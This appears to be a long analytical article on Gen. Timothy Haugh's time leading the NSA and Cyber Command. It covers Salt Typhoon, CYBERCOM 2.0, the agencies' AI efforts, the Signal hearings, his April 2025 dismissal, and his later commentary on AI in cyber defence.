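Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign, spied on telephone companies. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee that it was a "massive compromise" of American telecommunications, according to Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2*. Telephone networks hold information that is useful to spies even in peacetime, such as who calls whom, so Haugh's argument about Littleton does not apply to Salt Typhoon.

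Haugh said little in public about his agencies' response to Salt Typhoon. When Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked what offensive action the agencies had taken against the Chinese campaigns, Haugh replied that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given him clear guidance on an aggressive approach to restoring deterrence, and left the details for the closed session. Two weeks later Hartman told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agencies could observe the hackers and were helping companies build defences.

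Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, thought this was not enough. He complained that the attackers had faced no consequences for Salt Typhoon, or for earlier attacks going back to the one on Sony, and told Hartman that "you can't patch your way out of this". King believed the United States had the means to retaliate but lacked the will, and had no declared policy that would make an adversary expect retaliation.

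Haugh had been more confident a year earlier. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he told senators China and Russia both understood Cyber Command's capabilities, and offered to give examples in private. If deterrence needed restoring by March 2025, that understanding had evidently not been enough. But outsiders can see only the break-ins that became public, not the ones Cyber Command prevented, and China could have suffered consequences that it knew about but the American public did not. Outsiders therefore cannot fairly judge whether Haugh responded too weakly.

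### The 2024 election

Haugh also took over work already under way to defend the 2024 election. The joint Election Security Group, a successor to the team he had helped lead in 2018, had started well before the primaries and so before he took command. It coordinated cybersecurity, intelligence and operations to help domestic agencies protect the vote. In his April 2024 statement, Haugh said Russia would most likely try to influence the election. He promised that the group would focus on foreigners overseas and act in a "non-partisan manner".

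Neither that statement nor his answers to senators in March 2025 names an operation against election interference, so they don't show how much difference his teams made. By then King was more worried about the next election. The administration had dismissed 130 people at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that passed warnings to state election officials. King asked Gabbard whether the dismissals were in the national interest, and was turning to Haugh for his view when the chairman said King's time was up.

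### CYBERCOM 2.0

Haugh had more influence over CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to change how the Pentagon recruits, trains and equips its cyber forces. Nakasone had started the review, according to SIGNAL Media's *Cyber Command 2.0 Eyes Creation of a Cyber Innovation Warfare Center*, and Congress had asked for a new model. Haugh produced the recommendations and took them through two administrations.

Haugh described three main proposals to SIGNAL Media on 28 March 2025. The first was to manage the careers of skilled people more deliberately, by sending them to the most important jobs and rewarding them for improving. The second was a dedicated training centre, because the command was relying on its staff and working teams to teach what they learned from daily operations. The third was a Cyber Innovation Warfare Center, which would deliver new tools faster by building on an existing partnership with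 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He expected AI to be central to all three.

Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, approved the plan on 18 December 2024, about a month before leaving office. People familiar with the review told The Record that the plan fell short of the original vision and made only marginal changes (*Cyber Command overhaul gets Austin’s approval, but plan faces uncertain future*). In February 2025 Haugh gave House members a classified briefing on it, according to the Office of Rep. Luttrell's *House lawmakers receive first briefing on Cybercom 2.0 model* (2025). Hegseth then cut the time for planning its implementation from six months to 45 days. The final package had still not reached him on 28 March, six days before Haugh lost his job.

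The plan continued after Haugh's removal. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’* (2025) reported in November that it would create three new organisations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* matches them to recruiting, training and equipping, close to what Haugh had proposed. Officials now described the plan as much more ambitious than The Record's sources had. In *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton* (2026), Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, called it the command's most significant transformation since its creation.

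Critics writing in Lawfare argue that the new organisations copy ones the armed services already have, and that the plan delays a proper debate about a separate Cyber Force. Haugh has answered that the reforms would supply the building blocks for a new service if the country later needed one. He also pointed out, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*, that both administrations had endorsed the idea. Their endorsement shows political support, but it is not evidence that the plan will work.

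Readiness improved while Haugh was in command. Hartman said in April 2025 that over the previous year the cyber force had, for the first time, reached 80 per cent of its intended staffing and 70 per cent of its intended training. CYBERCOM 2.0 had not yet taken effect, so the improvement came from the services and earlier reforms. The command's civilian workforce was still just over half its intended size.

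### Artificial intelligence

Haugh also inherited Cyber Command's plan for AI. Congress had ordered a five-year roadmap, which the command finished in September 2023. The roadmap lists more than 100 activities, according to U.S. Cyber Command. In April 2024, Haugh set up a task force to carry it out. The task force's jobs were to bring AI into operations, help the command adopt it, and counter AI threats, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. At a conference that June, Haugh said the task force would replace "opportunistic" uses of AI with "systemic adoption", MeriTalk reported.

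The command moved most of the task force from headquarters into the Cyber National Mission Force, where people working on hard operational problems could use it. The team ran projects for 90 days at a time, planning to expand those that worked and abandon the rest. By April 2025, Hartman said, the command had tested AI for protecting the Pentagon's networks. It had also put large language models into its offensive tools and the kits that hunt forward teams carry. He called the network tests very successful but gave no figures.

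The command was still some way from adopting AI systemically in September 2026, when Matishak reported that its AI projects were scattered and that officials could not say who was in charge of them. One official said everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing. The large increase in the command's AI budget request, for fiscal 2027, also came after Haugh left.

The NSA had a clearer centre for its AI work, the AI Security Center, which Nakasone announced on 28 September 2023 and placed in the part of the agency that works with private companies (Fortune, 2023). The centre's page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". For instance, an attacker might slip false examples into the data a model learns from, or trick the model into disclosing secrets. The centre's new name follows the federal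 government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

Haugh's public remarks on AI security mostly concerned the models themselves. On 30 July 2024 he said that the Cyber Command task force was studying weaknesses in large language models, ways to secure them, and how foreign states could target them, according to Breaking Defense (2024). He also announced that the NSA was trying out "autonomous penetration testing", in which a commercial AI system probes a network as an attacker would, so that its owner can fix the weak points. People had previously done this by hand. If the trial succeeded, Haugh wanted to offer the service to companies through the NSA's centre for working with industry.

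In early September he told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the AI Security Center could help protect intellectual property and defend models so that people used them properly. The Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* reported that he also saw a role for the NSA in understanding what adversaries might do with AI. He had made his most specific forecast on that subject in April 2024, when he wrote that China and Russia would use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons. His 2023 answers to the Senate had not included this forecast.

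### The Signal hearings

Just over a week before his dismissal, Haugh appeared at the intelligence committees' annual hearings on threats to the country. The day before the first hearing, The Atlantic had revealed that senior officials had used the commercial messaging app Signal to discuss a coming attack on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Someone had mistakenly added the magazine's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, to the group chat. Most of the questions went to Gabbard and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, because they had been in the chat and Haugh had not.

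At the Senate hearing on 25 March, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Haugh whether the NSA would want to collect such private discussions if foreign officials were having them. Haugh replied that the agency's job was to warn of the "plans and intentions of adversary leaders". Ossoff then asked whether knowing the timing of air strikes would help a military prepare its air defences. Haugh said his agency tried to provide any advance warning. His answers criticised no one but implied that a foreign intelligence service would have valued the messages. Ratcliffe, asked next whether the episode was a huge mistake, said it was not.

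Jim Himes, a Democrat, opened the next day's House hearing by saying that Haugh and the other general at the table would "be gone" if they had set up such a chat. Gabbard conceded that day that it had been a mistake (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard calls Signal chats a 'mistake'*).

Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, asked Haugh whether the NSA had warned its employees against using Signal. Haugh said that it had issued advisories on how to use Signal and other encrypted apps, the BBC reported. Asked whether that was because there were risks in using the app, he answered, "There are." His answer was consistent with Ratcliffe's testimony that officials were allowed to use Signal for work. Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but it doesn't help if a spy has broken into one of the phones or someone has invited the wrong person to the chat.

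## The removal in April 2025 and what followed

President Trump fired Haugh on 3 April 2025, a little over a year into a job that officers traditionally hold for three. The administration gave no reason at the time and had still given no formal reason seven months later, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Most public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials and from Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who took credit for the dismissal.

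### The dismissal

In March, the month before Haugh's removal, Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's effort to shrink the federal government, wrote on X that "The NSA needs an overhaul". He met Haugh a week later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. The administration had already removed several senior officers in February, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Charles Q. Brown, and the head of the Navy, Lisa Franchetti.

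Loomer discussed staff loyalty with Trump in the Oval Office on Wednesday 2 April, according to *Congress demands answers after Trump abruptly fires head of National Security Agency* (Baldor, 2025), but Defense One's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* puts the meeting on Thursday. Wednesday is almost certainly right, because Trump acknowledged speaking to her that day (Myre, 2025, *Trump fires National Security Agency chief Gen. Timothy Haugh*).

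On Thursday, news came out that the White House had dismissed at least six members of the National Security Council staff. Late that night, people at the NSA and Cyber Command learned that Lieutenant General William Hartman, Haugh's deputy at the command, would temporarily lead both organisations. Senior military leaders had received no advance notice. One anonymous source told the Associated Press that the NSA had informed congressional leaders late on Wednesday. If that is correct, Trump decided within hours of seeing Loomer. The top Democrats on the intelligence committees did not announce the firing until late on Thursday.

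Wendy Noble, the NSA's civilian deputy director, lost her post at the same time. She stayed in government, though many reports say Trump fired her too. Four sources told The Record she had moved to the Pentagon office that oversees defence intelligence (The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command*). Sheila Thomas, the agency's executive director, took over her duties.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, thanked Haugh "for his decades of service to our nation" and wished his family well, but did not explain the decision. A general who leaves a four-star post drops back to two stars unless he moves to another senior post within 60 days. Haugh would have needed a nomination from the president who had just fired him, and he retired.

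### Accounts of the cause

Trump has said very little about Loomer's part. When reporters asked whether she had recommended the firings, he replied that "sometimes I listen to those recommendations, like I do with everybody", and said personnel decisions were his own. He also talked that day about letting go of people who "may have loyalties to somebody else", but he was answering a question about the National Security Council staff, not Haugh's dismissal.

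Loomer wrote on X that Haugh and Noble "have been disloyal to President Trump" and thanked Trump for accepting her "vetting materials". She objected that President Biden had appointed Haugh and that General Mark Milley had "HAND PICKED" him. Milley chaired the Joint Chiefs under both presidents and later called Trump "fascist to the core", according to Hubenko's *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit* (2025). In her post about Milley, Loomer wrote that Haugh "was referred for firing", according to Fox News' *NSA Director Timothy Haugh fired by Trump*.

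A senior intelligence official and another source, both anonymous, told CBS News that Loomer had played a role but that others around Trump had also pushed for the firing. Two sources said that Haugh's perceived closeness to Milley had counted against him (CBS News' *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*). Loomer had an obvious interest in exaggerating her influence, but the timing and these sources make it likely that she had some. Her visit may have settled a matter that others had already raised.

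Another theory was that Trump wanted to end the dual hat and needed Haugh out of the way. Sources told CBS News that the administration was considering a split. Uren (2025), in *MAGA's NSA Purge Will Get Messy*, expected Trump to put a loyal civilian in charge of the NSA and named two possible candidates from the technology industry. Trump eventually nominated one general for both jobs, so this explanation now looks weaker, though he may have had such a plan and dropped it. By law, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must first certify that a split would not unacceptably harm Cyber Command, and Trump's nominee for chairman, Dan Caine, had told senators that one person should hold both posts.

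### The charge of disloyalty

There is a serious case for letting a president replace an NSA director he does not trust. The director brings him secret information he cannot check himself. If the president suspects the director of working against him, he will discount the director's warnings, even if the suspicion is unfair. As head of Cyber Command, the same officer also carries out attacks on the president's orders, often out of public view. Loomer made a cruder version of this argument when she wrote that the NSA was arguably the most powerful intelligence agency in the world and that "we cannot allow for a Biden nominee to hold that position".

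Earlier presidents had not applied that rule to the NSA. Mike Rogers took charge of the agency under President Obama and stayed on under Trump until 2018. His successor, Paul Nakasone, was appointed under Trump and served under Biden for three years. Both were military officers like Haugh, and neither Trump nor Biden seems to have considered his predecessor's choice of officer a reason to remove him.

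Loomer's evidence about Haugh himself was thin. In public she pointed to his appointment by Biden, according to CBS News' *Ousted NSA head Gen. Tim Haugh on his firing*. The link to Milley adds little, because recommending senior officers for open posts was part of the chairman's job. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who knew Haugh, suspected that Loomer had read too much into a normal promotion. In PBS News' *Trump abruptly shakes up NSA leadership amid pressure from right-wing activist* (2025), he said that officers who reach the top of these agencies have to win promotion under every administration. Haugh's rise also began before Milley became chairman in 2019. Charles Moore had identified him as the Air Force's contender for the NSA and Cyber Command post in 2018, when Haugh took over the Cyber National Mission Force.

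Haugh's defenders often mention that he earned his second and third stars during Trump's first term. This shows little more than that the first Trump administration had no objection to him. If promotion under Milley was routine and is no evidence of Haugh's politics, neither is promotion under Trump.

Haugh told 60 Minutes that he was "absolutely not" disloyal and had got up every day committed to "meeting the expectations of the president". His denial is also limited evidence, since a disloyal officer would deny it too. His actions in office are more useful evidence. In his last weeks he was preparing the CYBERCOM 2.0 package on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's shortened timetable, and he told senators that Hegseth had given him clear guidance on deterring China.

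The closest thing to a sign of resistance is EVO25, a plan to consolidate the NSA's offices that the agency began around the time Trump returned to office. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that many people saw it as a way to keep Musk's team from imposing its own plan, and that the agency later abandoned it. Agencies often offer changes of their own to head off worse ones, though an impatient White House might have called this stalling. Neither Loomer nor the officials who spoke to CBS News cited the plan against Haugh.

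### Whether the president's authority settles the matter

Critics of the dismissal generally accepted that Trump had the power to make it. Nakasone praised the NSA's two top leaders and said that losing them was bound to cause disruption, but added that "at the end of the day, that's the president's choice" (The Record, *Nakasone on Cyber Command, NSA firings*). On 7 April, 23 Democratic senators and the independent Angus King wrote to Trump asking for a written justification and a briefing on any plan to split the NSA and Cyber Command, but they did not argue that the firing was illegal (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Reed, Coons Lead National Security Members in Letter Expressing Concern*, 2025).

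Whether Trump was right to remove Haugh depends on why he did it, and the administration did not give a reason. A president could lawfully fire an NSA director for taking bribes or for refusing to alter an intelligence report, but most people would call the first dismissal justified and the second an abuse.

The NSA's notice to the leaders of the intelligence committees also gave no reason for Haugh's removal, according to the Associated Press. Trump's supporters could argue that a president should not have to prove a case against every general he replaces, because some reasons are secret and others would needlessly embarrass the officer. This is a good argument against demanding a public explanation, but the committee leaders can receive secret ones.

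Senator Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, thought other officers would learn from the dismissal to withhold their best military advice. That could hurt Trump too, since an intelligence chief who fears for his job may soften bad news. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that Trump had fired a "nonpartisan, experienced leader" while keeping the officials who had used Signal to discuss an attack. Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, feared that Haugh had lost the post because of his honesty.

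Some Republicans objected as well. Mike Rounds called Haugh's departure "a loss for our nation" at a hearing six days later (The Washington Times (2025)). Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman and retired Air Force general, wrote that Haugh had been doing "a superb job" and that his removal set back cyber and signals intelligence operations.

The disloyalty charge looks unfounded on the public evidence. The broader argument, that Trump wanted someone of his own choosing, is more defensible, but it is less convincing because he did not have someone ready. The Senate did not confirm a permanent successor for eleven months.

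### The NSA after Haugh

Former officials predicted immediate harm. Jon Darby, the NSA's former director of operations, said that removing leaders who understood such complex work was "dangerous to the nation". Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cyber policy, called the change "destabilization" in the Cipher Brief article *Abrupt Changes at the Top of the National Security Agency Risk Destabilization*.

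Hartman's appointment limited the damage at first. He had worked alongside Haugh at Cyber Command and had led the Cyber National Mission Force, and Nakasone considered him qualified for both jobs. But he remained acting chief for almost a year. The White House planned to make him permanent but changed its mind, according to Defense One's *At NSA, a leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten operations and morale* (2025). Hartman could still set priorities and authorise operations, although Kori Schake, a defence scholar, told Breaking Defense that an unfilled post leaves nobody to do either. An acting chief's main difficulty is starting anything that takes years, because his staff have reason to wonder whether the next director will keep it.

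The agency also lost its top lawyer, April Falcon Doss, after Loomer recommended her removal. Other senior officials left voluntarily. Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the agency who described morale as "rather depressed" and blamed the loss of the boss and some of the agency's most talented people. By then programme cuts, buyouts and a government shutdown were adding to the strain, so the firing was only one of several causes.

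The staff cuts are easier to separate from Haugh's removal. The NSA shed around 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, ordinary departures and deferred resignation, under which employees agree to leave early but keep their pay for a set period (Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025)). The spy agencies first offered deferred resignation in February 2025, two months before Trump fired Haugh, according to Report's *US National Security Agency cuts its workforce by 2,000 people* (2025).

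The size of the workforce is classified, but a Maryland state fact sheet cited by Defense One (2025) puts it at 39,000. By that figure, the agency lost about 5 per cent of its staff. Defense One (2025) reported that September that the Pentagon's civilian workforce as a whole had shrunk by about 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of the administration. The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of staff, but they give no sign that Haugh's dismissal set off an unusual exodus. They also don't show who left. If a few dozen experienced analysts or hackers resigned over the firing, the total would barely change, but their loss might badly hurt the agency's work.

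The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd to lead the NSA and Cyber Command in March 2026. He had commanded Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, and was deputy head of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. He had no experience in cyber operations or signals intelligence, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. Nominees for the job are usually confirmed by voice vote, but Senator Ron Wyden, who thought Rudd unqualified, forced a recorded vote.

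At Rudd's first hearing, King asked whether the NSA and Cyber Command should develop a policy of deterring attacks through offensive cyber operations. Rudd said he was not sure it was his role to have an opinion. "Are you simply a lever puller?" King asked, according to Defense One's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026). Rudd wrote that he had "limited familiarity" with how collection under Section 702 worked, the same words Haugh had used in 2023 about searches for Americans.

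Rudd had used the NSA's intelligence for years, though, and his last post had focused largely on China, which Haugh had also ranked as the top threat. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Rudd "the right choice". Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked Rudd to pledge not to use the agency's tools for domestic surveillance, was satisfied with his answer, and voted for him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gen. Joshua Rudd confirmed as NSA, Cyber Command head* (2026).

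In September 2026 Rudd announced the largest reorganisation of the NSA in about a decade. He is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, mainly to get intelligence to military users faster. He gave the agency 30 days to make the changes, and the centres are due to be fully working by January 2027. Officials told Matishak that Rudd and his deputy know that moving so quickly will "break things". The last restructuring on this scale tried to merge the agency's offensive and defensive organisations, and current and former officials still consider it a failure.

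The reorganisation is the best evidence for the view that a president gains something by choosing his own director. A newcomer may find it easier to break up old directorates than someone who rose through the system would. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but thought its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He sits on the board of OpenAI, which gives him an interest in a government that organises itself around AI. But EVO25 suggests some reorganisation was coming whoever led the agency, and it is too early to know whether Rudd's version works.

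The NSA has been asking former staff to come back, according to Francis (2026) in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. This suggests a shortage of experienced staff, which the wider cuts probably did more to cause than Haugh's firing. Uren's other prediction, that allies would trust the agency less without Haugh, is hard for outsiders to test because intelligence partners seldom discuss such problems in public.

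### Haugh's work since retirement

In his first television interview after retiring, with 60 Minutes, Haugh denied the charge of disloyalty and warned about Chinese hacking. He has since taught at Yale and taken up his fellowship at Georgetown. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Timothy Dean Haugh*, he also founded a company, The Haugh Way, advises several others, and is a trustee of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI and data. A commercial speakers' agency offers his talks on managing risk (Harry Walker Agency's *General Tim Haugh*).

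His main public subject in 2026 has been AI in cyber defence. In March he joined fellow former NSA directors Nakasone, Rogers and Keith Alexander on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) reports his concern that organisations were putting AI agents into critical systems before anyone had decided who would be accountable for them. He wanted organisations to have rules on what they must protect and who answers for it, including when an AI system acts on its own.

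Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Reid Novotny, says the command would never release a tool that left humans out altogether. That rule covers the command's own operations, but a power company or hospital that buys an AI agent has no commander to set one.

In April Haugh told a conference at Vanderbilt University that AI-assisted attacks would hit poorly funded sectors hardest and that the federal government would have to step in (Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*). For example, AI makes it easy for an attacker to find a flaw in a small water utility's equipment, but the utility may have only one or two people who can install the fix. Haugh doubted that the White House's cyber office and "what is left at CISA", the civilian cybersecurity agency, could produce a plan that Congress would fund.

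Haugh has a financial interest in this subject. He advises Ballistic Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity companies and whose chair, Ted Schlein, moderated the RSA panel. Such companies gain when people take the threat from AI more seriously, and some of the federal money Haugh wants would probably go to firms like them. But people with no stake in his businesses could see the same gap. When Haugh spoke at Vanderbilt, the NSA had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, and CISA did not.
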